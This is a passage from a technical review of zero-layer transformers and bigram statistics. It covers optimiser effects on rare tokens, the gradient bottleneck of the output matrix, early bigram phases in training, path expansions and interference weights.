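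The squared loss is a large simplification. It barely changes between a probability of 0.001 and one of 0.00001, while cross-entropy differs by 4.6 nats whenever that token comes next. The squared loss also has a finite optimum for pairs that never occur, but under cross-entropy their logits fall forever. A full table removes the interaction between the two matrices, so learning about "Monday" has no effect on "Tuesday". *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) studies a bigram model of limited width under Zipf's law, but with random features instead of learned embeddings.

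### Training on small samples

Kunstner and Bach also assume that every step uses the whole text. In practice each step uses a batch, a random sample of the text. They estimate that the rarest pair appears about once in a billion tokens, so a batch of a million tokens would contain it only about once in a thousand steps. *Stochastic Gradient Descent on the Linear Bigram Model*, a 2026 conference paper, adds batches to the squared-loss model. The expected loss is exactly the loss of full-text gradient descent plus a term due to sampling noise. Only tokens above a cutoff frequency have had enough updates.

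Everett and Paquette (2026) trained what amounts to a zero-layer transformer in *Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum with Sparse Updates in High Dimensions*. It had one embedding and one unembedding vector for each of Pythia's 4,096 most frequent tokens, and it learned from pairs of adjacent tokens in Wikipedia articles. A token's embedding gets a gradient only if the token occurs in the batch as a current token. Every row of W_U gets a gradient at every step, because the softmax gives every token some probability.

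They compared gradient descent with and without momentum, which replaces the gradient with a running average of recent gradients. Momentum hardly helped with small batches, where sampling noise limits the learning rate for all tokens about equally. With large batches, the most common token limits the learning rate, and momentum raises that limit. In their simplified squared-loss theory, the number of steps needed to reduce the error by a constant factor approaches κ/4 without momentum and √κ/4 with it, where κ is the frequency of the most common token divided by that of the rarest. If 4,096 tokens followed Zipf's law exactly, that would be about 1,000 steps without momentum and 16 with it.

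Adam makes faster progress but can learn less accurate probabilities. Kar considers tokens that rarely come next. Training pushes such a token's logit down slightly each time the token fails to appear, and up by a large amount when it does appear. Gradient descent adds up these pushes, which balance when the predicted probability matches the true frequency. Adam divides them by a running estimate of gradient size. This estimate is highest just after the token appears, which shrinks the upward push, and then decays, which enlarges the downward ones. The pushes therefore balance at a probability that is too low, and a smaller learning rate does not correct this.

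Kar tested this with data from a known bigram table over 2,048 tokens. The model was close to a zero-layer transformer but had an MLP layer between the embedding and the output.

| Training method | Predicted probability of rare tokens, relative to their frequency | KL divergence from the true table, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| Adam, running estimate over about 1,000 steps | 0.94 | 0.16 |
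| Adam, running estimate over about 20 steps | 0.07 | 0.23 |

The shortfall for gradient descent comes from incomplete training. Each batch contained only 256 pairs, and the "rare" tokens were expected to appear in fewer than one batch in twenty. With millions of tokens per batch, as is typical when training large models, Kar expects a strong effect only for extremely rare tokens.

### The output matrix as a bottleneck for gradients

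The prediction error has V coordinates, but the gradient it produces for an embedding has only d. Backpropagation multiplies the error by the transpose of W_U, which discards the part of the error orthogonal to all d columns of W_U. Godey and Artzi argue that this loss of information slows training in language models of all kinds, separately from any limit on what the models can represent.

They measured the discarded part in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3, and found that it had 95 to 99% of the length of the full error. The surviving part has 14 to 31% of the original length, not 1 to 5%, because the two parts are at right angles and their lengths combine by Pythagoras' theorem. This is consistent with the cosine similarities of 0.1 to 0.3 that they report. A random choice of 768 directions out of 50,257 would preserve about 12% of the length. The best choice would preserve much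 more, since fewer than 1,000 directions can capture 70% of the error in Pythia-1B. Trained output matrices evidently do not line up with the main directions of the error.

To measure the effect on training, Godey and Artzi trained eight models with about 2 billion parameters on 11 billion tokens. The models had the same layers but output matrices of different ranks, from 32 to 4,096. The highest-rank model matched the lowest-rank model's final loss after 700 million tokens, about 16 times as fast. Its average benchmark score was 50.8%, compared with 42.0% for the lowest-rank model. But a low rank also restricts which predictions a model can make, so the gradients may not account for the whole difference.

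The second experiment avoids that problem. In an artificial language called SpamLang, every sequence repeats a single random token, and a width of 2 is enough in principle to predict the sequences almost perfectly. A 30-layer transformer of width 576 learned the language easily with small vocabularies, but with 131,072 tokens it failed at every learning rate tried. Each token occurred about 300 times in training, but in only about five of the 640,000 training sequences, compared with 625 for a vocabulary of 1,024. Enlarging the vocabulary therefore made each token rarer as well as tightening the bottleneck, and rarity alone could explain some of the failure.

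Godey and Artzi tried three remedies that keep the usual output layer, including a penalty that pushes W_U towards orthogonality, but all three slowed training.

In a deep transformer, nearly all the layers depend on the compressed gradient. In an untied zero-layer transformer, only W_E does, and it holds half of the parameters. Each row of W_U gets the errors for its own token directly, although it also has to combine V errors, one for each current token, into a vector of d numbers. The three-token model shows how one matrix can make up for the other. Suppose B is followed by A three quarters of the time and by B otherwise, but the model predicts 3/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The errors are 0, −1/8 and 1/8. The embedding of B gets no gradient, because the only nonzero row of W_U is the one for A, where the error is zero. The rows of W_U for B and C get gradients, and once they differ, the embedding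 can respond to the error too. But the model uses the same rows for every current token, so changing them also disturbs its predictions after A and C.

One training step can change the table of logits by a table of rank at most 2d, which is 1,536 for a model with GPT-2's dimensions. How much this slows a zero-layer transformer depends on the rank of its errors. Godey and Artzi prove that this rank is close to V if most tokens are the only observed follower of some context. This condition is plausible for long contexts, most of which occur once, but most single tokens have many followers in a large corpus. Their proof for batches is more relevant, because a token that occurs once in a batch has only one follower there. It applies near the end of training, when the model's predictions are close to the bigram table.

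## Do larger transformers behave like this model early in training?

Early in training, larger language models make predictions much like those of a zero-layer transformer. They first match the overall token frequencies, then come close to the bigram table, and then move away from both as they start to use earlier tokens. Several groups have found this order in transformers and in other kinds of network. However, the similarity doesn't show that the predictions come from W_U W_E.

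### Token frequencies, then bigrams

In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) trained four models on books and Wikipedia articles. Two were transformers with just under 110 million parameters each: BERT, which fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides, and a version of GPT-2. The other two were LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time.

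They measured the average surprisal of each of 611 words at about 200 points in training. It began near 14.9 bits, the value for uniform guessing over their vocabulary. For many words, it then moved towards the surprisal implied by the word's overall frequency, even when this made the prediction worse, as with "lollipop". A word that makes up one token in a million has a surprisal of 19.9 bits under a model that predicts from frequencies alone, so learning the frequencies raises its surprisal by 5 bits. The average loss still falls because such words are rare. A word's frequency alone accounted for 91 to 94% of the variation in when the models learned it, which fits the slow learning of rare tokens described above.

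Chang and Bergen also measured how far the models' predictions were from the token frequencies and from the bigram table, using the KL divergence over 16,000 sequences. In all four models, the divergence from the frequencies fell to a minimum and then rose. The divergence from the bigram table reached its minimum later and then rose too.

A model's divergence from the bigram table can fall even if the model ignores the current token. In the three-token chain, a model that predicts uniformly after B has a divergence of 0.52 bits from the bigram probabilities. If it switches to the overall frequencies of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the divergence drops to 0.19 bits, although the model still ignores the B. Chang and Bergen attribute most of the early fall to this effect. Their evidence for a bigram phase comes from later in training, when the models moved away from the overall frequencies but still got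 closer to the bigram table.

The same overlap complicates measurements inside a model. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) uses probes, simple regressions that predict a quantity from a model's internal vectors, at 19 points in training. The probes predicted a token's log frequency best. They did much worse on the PMI, which leaves out the log frequency, than on the bigram log probability. A probe that seems to detect bigram knowledge may therefore mostly be detecting token frequencies.

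*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) makes a much broader comparison, using 1,418 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models include two architectures that are not transformers, Mamba and RWKV. For about 78,000 words in natural sentences, the paper correlates each model's log probabilities with those from n-gram counts of that model's training text. The correlation peaked first for single words, then for pairs, then for longer sequences in order, up to five words. As the correlation with longer sequences rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, especially in larger models.

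The researchers also trained 18 transformer, Mamba and RWKV models on the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of different architectures had correlations of at least 0.93. The order of learning evidently depends little on the details of the transformer.

### Pythia on text generated from bigrams

Belrose and colleagues tested the Pythia models on 2,049-token sequences that they generated from the Pile's bigram table, drawing each token based only on the one before it. An optimal zero-layer transformer achieves the lowest possible loss on such text, 2.04 bits per byte. A model's loss above this minimum is therefore its average divergence from the bigram table, in bits per byte.

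The loss fell steeply to a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,024, and then fell again. On text generated from token frequencies alone, the low point came earlier. Both low points came within the first 0.2% of Pythia's 143,000 training steps. Belrose and colleagues found nearly the same curves in training runs with different random seeds. A longer learning-rate warm-up did not consistently change the curves' shape.

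The rise after step 256 is what one would expect from a model that has started to use earlier tokens. These tokens help predict real text, but in the artificial text they are irrelevant once the current token is known, so a model that relies on them makes worse predictions.

The second fall seems to come from the model estimating the bigram statistics from the sequence itself, rather than from a return to zero-layer behaviour. A zero-layer transformer without position information should have about the same average loss at every position in this text. The largest Pythia model's loss was uniform across positions early in training, but in later checkpoints it declined over the course of each sequence. The timing fits this explanation only loosely, because the average loss began to fall again around step 1,024 but the model showed this kind of learning on bigram text only after step 8,000.

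### The stages of a small attention-only model

Hoogland and colleagues tracked the training of a much smaller transformer more closely. It had two attention layers, no MLP layers, a width of 256, a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens and about 3 million parameters. They trained it on roughly 5 billion tokens from the Pile over 50,000 steps. To divide training into stages, they estimated how freely the weights could change without affecting the loss, and put the boundaries where this estimate levelled off.

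The first stage ended at step 900, after about 92 million tokens. Around that point, the model's predictions were closest to the bigram table. Hoogland and colleagues measured this with the cross-entropy between the table and the predictions at 5,000 fixed positions in real text. Its minimum was 0.3 nats above the table's entropy. This difference is the average KL divergence, and it means the model gave likely next tokens about 74% of the probability they have in the table, on geometric average.

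The remaining gap has several possible causes. The model may not have learned the rarer pairs yet, or its width may have been too small to represent the bigram table. It may also have begun to use earlier tokens, which improves its predictions but moves them away from the table.

The changes in the model's predictions on sample texts are consistent with a bigram stage. By step 900, the model had become better at completing words that the tokeniser splits in two, such as "about" ("ab", "out"). Between steps 900 and 6,500, it improved on words split into more pieces, such as "Linux" ("L", "in", "ux"), where predicting "ux" well requires more context than the token "in".

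Position information became useful at the same time. Before step 900, setting the position vectors to zero barely changed the loss at any of the 13 positions tested. Afterwards, it noticeably raised the loss. Unlike a bigram table, which doesn't need positions, a model that relies on the token two places back needs some way to find it.

A one-layer model with the same design also came closest to the bigram table at step 900, and began to use positions then. Five training runs of the two-layer model all went through the same first four stages. The researchers suggest that the small vocabulary may have made the end of the bigram stage more distinct, because each pair of tokens is rarer with a larger vocabulary.

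Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, compared the same two-layer model with actual zero-layer and one-layer transformers trained in the same way. They measured the KL divergence between these models' predictions and those of the two-layer model throughout its training. The two-layer model first behaved like the zero-layer transformer and then like the one-layer one. It started to diverge from the one-layer model in the third stage, which began at step 6,500. This comparison avoids one weakness of the bigram score, because a trained zero-layer transformer has the same limited width as the two-layer model and the same difficulty with rare pairs.

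### Do the predictions come from W_U W_E?

All of these measures compare predictions, and a transformer can produce bigram predictions in more than one way. An attention head that attends only to the current token acts as a linear map A, as in Liu's experiments. Leaving aside normalisation, the logits become

W_U W_E t + W_U A W_E t = W_U (I + A) W_E t

where I is the identity matrix. They still depend only on the current token, but part of the bigram table now comes from the head. An MLP layer can contribute in a similar way, with a nonlinear function in place of A. In the extreme case, W_U W_E could be a poor bigram table and the layers could correct all of its errors.

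BERT shows that a bigram phase doesn't require the direct path. When BERT predicts a hidden token, its input at that position is a marker that is the same for every hidden token. The direct path from this marker can supply overall token frequencies, but it has no information about the neighbours. BERT must get that information through attention, and it went through a bigram phase anyway. (Its version of the bigram table combined the token before the gap with the token after it.)

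GPT-2 has an architectural reason to favour adjacent tokens. The token it predicts comes right after the current token, and W_U W_E connects the two before the attention layers have learned anything. Chang and Bergen argue that neither GPT-2 nor BERT has such a reason, because both encode positions only through learned vectors, but their argument holds only for BERT.

Wang and colleagues found that one head in the first layer of the two-layer model attends almost entirely to the current token by the end of training, so it could play the role of A. They do not fully understand what it does, and they identified it from its behaviour long after step 900, so it may have had no part in the bigram stage. The test with the position vectors doesn't show whether it did, either. Setting them to zero stops heads from selecting a token by its position, but a head can still attend to the current token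 because of its content, or average over all earlier tokens.

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) estimated how small random changes to the weights of each attention head in this model would affect the prediction of individual tokens. This gave every token in its context a list of 16 numbers, one per head. At step 900, these lists hardly differed between kinds of token, such as the beginnings of words, the ends of words and numbers, and a single direction accounted for 98.8% of the variation in the lists. The differences between kinds of token grew quickly between steps 900 and 9,000.

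One would expect this if the heads had not yet specialised and the direct path largely determined the model's predictions. But the analysis covered only the heads, not W_E or W_U, so the evidence is indirect. The single direction was also nearly as dominant at the end of training, when it accounted for 95.2% of the variation.

Comparing W_U W_E itself with the bigram table at each checkpoint would give better evidence, as would removing the layers' outputs to see whether the bigram predictions remain. The weight formula of Im and colleagues supports the direct path, but it describes a model without a learned embedding or MLP layers. The work on bigram subnetworks, covered in a later section, looks for the weights responsible for bigram predictions in ordinary transformers at several checkpoints.

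### Why bigrams come first

The usual explanation is that learning bigrams greatly reduces loss and takes only a very simple function. In Chang and Bergen's experiments, the average divergence between the bigram table and the token frequencies was 3.86 bits. On the text that supplied the counts, a model saves exactly this much per token by using the current token as well as the frequencies. Over all of training, the loss of their GPT-2 fell from 14.9 bits per token to 4.9 (a perplexity of 30.2). The step from frequencies to bigrams therefore accounts for almost two fifths of the total improvement, although counts of rare pairs exaggerate it somewhat.

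Early in training, a transformer can use the current token more easily than earlier ones, because the current token's embedding is in the residual stream at full strength from the first step. Attention starts out spread almost evenly, so at the hundredth position each token supplies only about 1% of what a head copies. The head has to learn both where to attend and what to copy before it is of much use.

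Belrose and colleagues give a more general argument. They write a network's average loss as a series whose terms involve the statistics of its input, starting with averages and then correlations between pairs of coordinates. They expect the early terms to matter first because the later ones start out much smaller. For text in one-hot form, they prove that these statistics are n-gram frequencies, so the network should learn the frequencies of single tokens first, then pairs, then triples. However, their n-grams can have gaps, so the argument doesn't distinguish pairs of adjacent tokens from pairs ten tokens apart. Something else must explain why adjacent pairs come first, perhaps the larger gain from the current token or the direct path.

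Transformers may learn bigrams early because bigrams improve predictions a lot, because the direct path makes them simple to compute, or both. One could test this by training a transformer on text that alternates between tokens from two unrelated books. Adjacent pairs would be almost useless for prediction, while pairs two tokens apart would carry the usual bigram information. If the size of the improvement matters, the transformer should learn the pairs two apart instead of the adjacent ones. If the direct path matters too, it should learn them more slowly than it learns bigrams in ordinary text. Learning them just as fast would be evidence against the idea that bigrams come first because they are simple to compute.

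Transformers may learn bigrams early because bigrams reduce the loss substantially, or because the direct path from embedding to unembedding makes them easy to learn. The existing evidence supports the first explanation more clearly. In the Markov chain task described earlier, where stored bigrams barely improve predictions, the transformers learned in-context statistics instead. BERT did go through a bigram phase, but it got there through attention.

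### Why training can slow down at the bigram solution

A model that has learned the bigram table still has much to gain from earlier tokens, but its gradient can be close to zero. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* gives a general condition for this. For any weight w, the slope of the loss is the average over all contexts of

sum over b of [Q(b|context) − P(b|context)] × (slope of ln Q(b|context) with respect to w)

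Suppose the model's predictions and the slopes of ln Q depend only on the current token. Then all contexts that end in the token *a* have the same slopes, so only the average error over those contexts matters. If the model has learned the bigram table, this average is zero, even though the errors in individual contexts can be large.

A zero-layer transformer inside a larger one can meet this condition. An attention head multiplies the vectors it attends to by two matrices in turn. If both are zero, the head adds nothing to the residual stream and both matrices have zero gradient, just as when W_E and W_U both start at zero. So if we add such heads to a zero-layer transformer at its optimum, the larger model's gradient is zero. Real heads start with small random matrices, so their gradients are small but nonzero, and training can slowly leave this point.

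The paper's main theorem concerns in-context n-grams rather than a stored bigram table. The researchers construct simplified two-layer transformers that predict by counting what followed earlier occurrences of the last few tokens in the sequence. They prove that if such a model uses fewer tokens than the data requires, its gradient approaches zero as the sequences get longer and the weights get larger. In an experiment with a five-token vocabulary and sequences of length 32, each token depended on the previous two. The loss levelled off twice before reaching its final value. At first, both heads in the first layer attended evenly to all previous tokens. Both then attended to the previous token, and finally one switched to the token two places back.

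These results help explain why training slows down near a simple solution, but not why it gets there. Under certain assumptions, training would also slow down near a model that used only the token two places back. Not every model visibly stalls, either. Pythia's loss on bigram text reached its minimum and began to rise without a long plateau.

### Effects later in training

Bigrams may still influence a model that no longer predicts from them alone. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) examines how strongly small Pythia models prefer the right answer to factual questions over a wrong one. Counts of n-grams in the training text predicted how this preference developed. In the models with 70 and 160 million parameters, single-token frequencies mattered less as training went on. By the end, bigrams and trigrams had the most influence,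 with trigrams weighted 2.7 to 4.9 times as heavily as single tokens.

*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) proposes the "Bigram Hypothesis", which holds that strongly misleading word statistics during a model's bigram phase can leave it assigning higher probability to an ungrammatical sentence than to its grammatical counterpart long afterwards. The evidence comes from testing OPT, a family of language models from Meta, on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In one pair, "Patrick is irritating to talk to" is grammatical and "Patrick is about to talk to" is not, but the relevant word frequencies in a large corpus of American English favour "about" by 649 to 1.

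A persistent error of this kind could also come from later training, because the misleading word pairs stay in the training text throughout and could keep pushing the model towards the wrong sentence. One could test whether the early phase is responsible by removing those pairs from only the first part of training and checking whether the error still appears.

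## What becomes of the zero-layer term when layers are added?

A transformer with layers still contains W_U W_E as its direct path. Training adjusts this term together with the terms from the layers, so it no longer has to match the bigram table by itself.

### Multiplying out a one-layer model

In a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP layer, biases or normalisation, the attention layer's input at position i is W_E t_i, where t_i is the one-hot vector of the token at that position.

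Each attention head h computes an attention weight α_h(i, j) for every position j up to and including i. These weights are positive and add up to 1. The head multiplies the vector at each position by its own d by d matrix, W_OV, and adds the weighted sum to the residual stream:

output of head h at position i = sum over j of α_h(i, j) W_OV W_E t_j

The unembedding reads the embedding plus the outputs of all the heads:

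logits at i = W_U (W_E t_i + sum over h and j of α_h(i, j) W_OV W_E t_j)

Multiplying out the brackets gives the path expansion of Elhage and colleagues:

logits at i = W_U W_E t_i + sum over h and j of α_h(i, j) (W_U W_OV W_E) t_j

The first term, the direct path, has exactly the form of a zero-layer transformer. Each head adds another V × V table, W_U W_OV W_E. Its entry in row c and column a is how much the logit of c rises when the head attends only to token a.

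The attention weights also come from a table of this size. Ignoring the effect of position, the score of position j is the entry of W_E^T W_QK W_E for the tokens at i and j, where W_QK is the head's second d by d matrix. A softmax over j turns the scores into weights. A model with 12 heads, the usual number in the Anthropic study, therefore amounts to 25 tables of this size.

The direct path depends only on the current token, t_i. It can therefore change only how t_i affects the prediction of the next token, and for a given t_i it makes the same adjustment in every context.

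### Why the direct path is not the bigram table

A head that attends to the current token can supply part of the bigram table. The current token also helps determine which other tokens a head attends to. In one of their one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied, meaning that they raised the logits of the tokens they attended to. These heads tended to attend only to tokens that could plausibly come next, so their output reflected something like bigram statistics.

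The direct path then only has to supply what the other paths don't. Elhage and colleagues describe it as "a kind of 'residual'". In their models it often seemed to represent bigrams that no general grammatical rule covers, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

A small example shows how different such a remainder can look. Suppose only "Obama", "Smith" and "said" can follow a first name, and a head that attends to the current token responds to all first names alike. It adds ln 4 to the logit of "Smith", ln 3 to the logit of "said" and nothing to the logit of "Obama". This gives probabilities of 4/8, 3/8 and 1/8, which are correct after "John". After "Barack", "Obama" should have a probability of 0.90, so the direct path's entry for "Barack" followed by "Obama" is ln 63, or 4.14, and all its other entries are zero.

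| Current token | Source of the probabilities | Obama | Smith | said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | Bigram table and full model | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| John | Softmax of the direct path alone | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Barack | Bigram table and full model | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Barack | Softmax of the direct path alone | 0.97 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

The full model reproduces the bigram table exactly, while the direct path by itself gives a uniform prediction after "John". Moving the head's contribution into W_U W_E and setting the head's output to zero would give the same predictions. The loss depends only on the sum of the paths' outputs, so it doesn't determine how much each path contributes.

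Adding paths that use earlier tokens also changes the direct path. Suppose "Obama" follows "Barack" 99% of the time in articles that have already mentioned the surname and 81% of the time in others. If the two cases are equally common, the bigram probability is 90%. A copying head can raise the logit of "Obama" where the surname has already appeared and add nothing elsewhere. The direct path alone then sets the prediction in the other articles, so its probability for "Obama" has to be 81%.

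In both examples, the full model's average prediction for b over all contexts ending in a equals the bigram probability. For example, the average of 99% and 81% is 90%. This equality holds at the optimum whenever training can set each entry of W_U W_E freely. The slope of the loss for each entry is then the same as in a zero-layer transformer, but with the full model's average prediction in place of Q(b|a), and at the optimum that slope is zero. The bigram table therefore constrains the average output of the whole model but does not determine the direct path's own values. Real models meet the condition only approximately, because they are narrow and their heads use the same W_E and W_U.

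### How the number of paths grows

In a model with two attention layers, the second layer's input is the embedding plus everything the first layer added. Multiplying out gives the direct path, one term for each head in either layer, and one term for each pair of a first-layer head and a second-layer head. With 12 heads per layer, that makes 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 terms, or 13². A model with L such layers has 13^L terms, only one of which is the direct path. For 12 layers, the total is about 23 trillion.

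Elhage and colleagues call the pairs virtual attention heads. If both heads attend to the previous token, for example, the pair moves information forward by two positions. To measure how much the pairs mattered in a two-layer model, the researchers first ran the model and saved all the attention weights. They then ran it again with those weights fixed and the heads' outputs removed, which left only the direct path. Further runs restored the single heads and then the pairs. The change in loss at each step showed how much the restored terms contributed. The pairs contributed little, so the researchers concluded that efforts to understand that model should prioritize the direct path and the single heads.

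This procedure counts only one way that layers interact. The first layer also changes where the second layer's heads attend, but the expansion takes the attention weights as given, so it doesn't show this effect separately. A head that copies a name from earlier in the text may depend on the first layer to find it, as in the "Doctor Gigamuru" example. The direct path involves no attention weights, so its term stays the same however the heads interact.

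### MLP layers and the final normalisation

MLP layers break the expansion because they apply a nonlinear function to a sum. Suppose a neuron outputs its input if the input is positive, and 0 otherwise. If it receives 1 from the embedding and −1 from an attention head, its output is 0. Applying the function to each input separately would give 1 and 0, which add up to 1. There is no unique way to divide the neuron's actual output between the embedding and the head.

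The direct path remains when MLP layers are added, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream and leaves the embedding in place. The logits are still W_U W_E t_i plus other terms, though the terms that pass through MLP layers no longer split into simple paths. MLP layers can also store bigrams, and they hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

The final layer normalisation does affect the direct path. It divides the whole residual stream by its standard deviation s, so the direct path contributes

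W_U W_E t_i / s

apart from the mean and the learned factors, which one can merge into the matrices. In a deeper model, unlike in a zero-layer one, s depends on every path. Suppose the embedding is (1, −1) and the layers add (3, −3). The sum is (4, −4), with a standard deviation of 4, so the direct path contributes a quarter of the logits it would contribute if the layers had added nothing. The same token can have a strong direct effect in one context and a weak one in another.

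There are then two ways to measure a component's contribution. One keeps s at its value in the full model. The other removes the component, recomputes s and measures the change in the logits. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared the two for every attention head of the smallest GPT-2 model, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. On average, the two measurements differed by 49% of the size of the effect of removal. These results are for heads, but the direct path goes through the same normalisation.

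Baroni and colleagues also removed the normalisation from trained GPT-2 models. They replaced the standard deviation with a fixed average, one normalisation layer at a time, and trained the model a little further after each replacement. The difference between the two measures fell to zero. The loss rose by only 0.03 to 0.10 nats on text similar to the training data, although the largest model became extremely overconfident on a few sequences with unfamiliar characters. In these models, W_U W_E enters the logits at the same scale in every context.

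Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, keep the nonlinear parts. A network of L linear blocks is a sum of 2^L paths, one for each set of blocks that a signal can pass through. For a nonlinear block, they use the first terms of a Taylor series to approximate the block's function near each of the vectors that make up its input, then take a weighted average of the results. This also gives separate paths, plus a remainder for the approximation error. The remainder doesn't generally vanish as terms are added, so they present the method as a way to rewrite a network rather than approximate it to any desired accuracy. Some paths depend on only one token, so a program can evaluate them for the whole vocabulary without any text.

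### The dispute over skip-trigrams

Elhage and colleagues claimed that one can read the behaviour of a one-layer attention-only model from its weights without running it. On their account, the model combines a bigram table with several tables of skip-trigrams. A skip-trigram consists of an earlier token, the current token and a possible next token, as in "keep ... in mind". Each attention head has two tables. In this example, one gives how strongly "in" attends to "keep", and the other gives how much attention to "keep" raises the logit of "mind".

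This reading can expose mistakes. A head that raises both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay" must also raise "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind", because what it adds after attending to "keep" doesn't depend on the current token. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their models.

The objection is that the attention weights of a head add up to 1. If one token gets more attention, the others get less, so the effect of an earlier token depends on which other tokens are present. A fixed table of skip-trigrams cannot express this. A model with four possible texts is enough to prove it:

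| Text | Next token |
|---|---|
| K M Q | yes |
| L N Q | yes |
| K N Q | no |
| L M Q | no |

Suppose each earlier token adds a fixed amount to the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". Call these amounts k, l, m and n, and let q be the contribution of the direct path from Q. The model gets the first two texts right only if k + m + q and l + n + q are positive, and the last two only if k + n + q and l + m + q are negative. But each pair sums to k + l + m + n + 2q, which can't be both positive and negative.

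A single attention layer with two heads can solve the task. When L is present, the first head attends to it and adds nothing to the logits. Otherwise, it attends to M or N, and raises the logit of "yes" for M and of "no" for N. The second head works the same way, but with K in place of L and the two answers swapped. In every text, exactly one head changes the logits, and it gives the right answer.

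Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, credits Shlegeris with the point that one-layer transformers can do more than skip-trigrams, and gives a trained model as another example. Each prompt contains two different names, then one of them again, then a marker, and the model has to give the name that appeared only once. A one-layer model with one head gave each name a probability of about 50%, while a model with two heads was always right. The first head added roughly the sum of the two names' vectors and the second added roughly the correct name's vector minus the wrong one's, so the wrong name cancelled out. The direct path could not help because it depends only on the current token, which was always the same marker.

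However, this task is a weaker test than the four texts above, because a skip-trigram table that takes positions into account can solve it by making the names in the first two places more likely and the name in the third less likely. Adhikari's result is still evidence about what training finds, since the second head's attention changed with the order of the names.

Chris Olah, a co-author of the Anthropic paper, replied that the behaviour is best understood as competition between skip-trigrams. Olah compared attention to protein binding. A protein with a high binding affinity can block another, but a list of affinities still correctly describes the proteins, as long as one remembers that they compete. Olah had known that skip-trigrams compete for attention but hadn't realised that this could produce such behaviour, and promised to add a clarification to the paper. The phrase "independent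 skip-trigram models" was meant to say that the heads are independent of each other, not the skip-trigrams within a head.

The two sides therefore agree on the mathematics but dispute whether a weight means anything without the text that the model processes. Suppose a head suggests related nouns in news articles but, in computer code, attends to programming keywords and adds nothing. Its table would list the noun pairs without making it obvious that they have no effect in code. This counts against reading weights in isolation. Olah's main concern is the opposite risk, that an explanation based on particular text will fail on other text. In an early study of arithmetic, Olah found patterns that looked convincing on arithmetic expressions, but the components involved mostly did other things in the full training data.

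The direct path has no attention weights, so competition for attention doesn't affect it. Apart from the final normalisation, its entry for b after a is the amount it adds to the logit of b whenever a is the current token. But the broader objection, that one cannot tell what a weight is for without the data and the other weights, still applies. For example, one cannot calculate the bigram probability from an entry of 4.14 for "Obama" after "Barack" without the contributions of the other paths.

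### Large weights that do no useful work

An entry of W_U W_E can also be large merely as a side effect of a narrow width. A narrow model has to represent thousands of tokens with a few hundred coordinates (the rank bound described earlier), so their vectors overlap. Suppose the rows of W_U are random unit vectors at a width of 256. Moving an embedding far enough along b's row to raise b's logit by 10 changes the logit of a typical unrelated token by about 0.6. In a vocabulary of 4,096, the largest increase among unrelated tokens is about 2.

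Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such side effects interference weights. They studied them in a small network that had to compress 100 features (properties of the input that a network represents), each active 2% of the time, into 20 dimensions and then recover them. Ideally, each feature would affect only its own recovered value, but the product of the learned matrices also connected different features. When they trained a second network from another random start, the useful weights were positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

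In that network, the useful weights were clearly larger than the rest. A second network had 128 features in 16 dimensions, with more complicated connections between the features. Its useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would not have separated the two kinds. Olah and colleagues described these results as preliminary and suggested defining an interference weight either by its difference from the ideal weight or by its effect on the loss.

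In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson looked for these weights in a one-layer transformer trained on English text and code. The model has a width of 256, four heads, an MLP layer, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. It has no normalisation, so the path expansion holds at a fixed scale. The researchers trained a substitute for the MLP layer, with 4,096 features that are easier to interpret than neurons. They then multiplied out the matrices between tokens, positions, features and logits, which gave 331 million weights in six groups. One group, the direct path, includes all 16.8 million weights from a current token to a next token.

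Turner and colleagues scored these weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's predictions would change without the weight, measured by the KL divergence. Helpfulness is how much the loss would rise without it, so a harmful weight has a negative value. For a direct-path weight w from token a to token b, their formulas become

effectiveness = ½ w² P(a) × (average of p (1 − p))

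helpfulness = P(a) × [w P(b|a) + average of ln (1 − p (1 − exp(−w)))]

where p is the full model's probability for b, and the averages are over the positions where a is the current token. If b never follows a, the first term in the square brackets is zero and the second is negative for any positive w, so a positive weight is always harmful. How harmful it is depends on p. The following values are for two weights of the same size, w = 3, each time a occurs.

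| How often b follows a | p | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 0.5 | 1.1 nats | 0.86 nats |
| Never | 0.001 | 0.0045 nats | −0.00095 nats |

The loss thus exerts little pressure to remove a large but useless weight, as long as other paths keep the token's probability low.

The researchers' main example is a weight of this kind. In "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct-path weight from "IN" points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. That weight was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights by effectiveness put "T" first and "E" second, and both do follow "IN".

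The same prediction shows that a single path's output may bear little resemblance to the final output. With the position vector included, the direct path gave its highest logit to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". None ranked "E" first, but all three gave it a fairly high logit.

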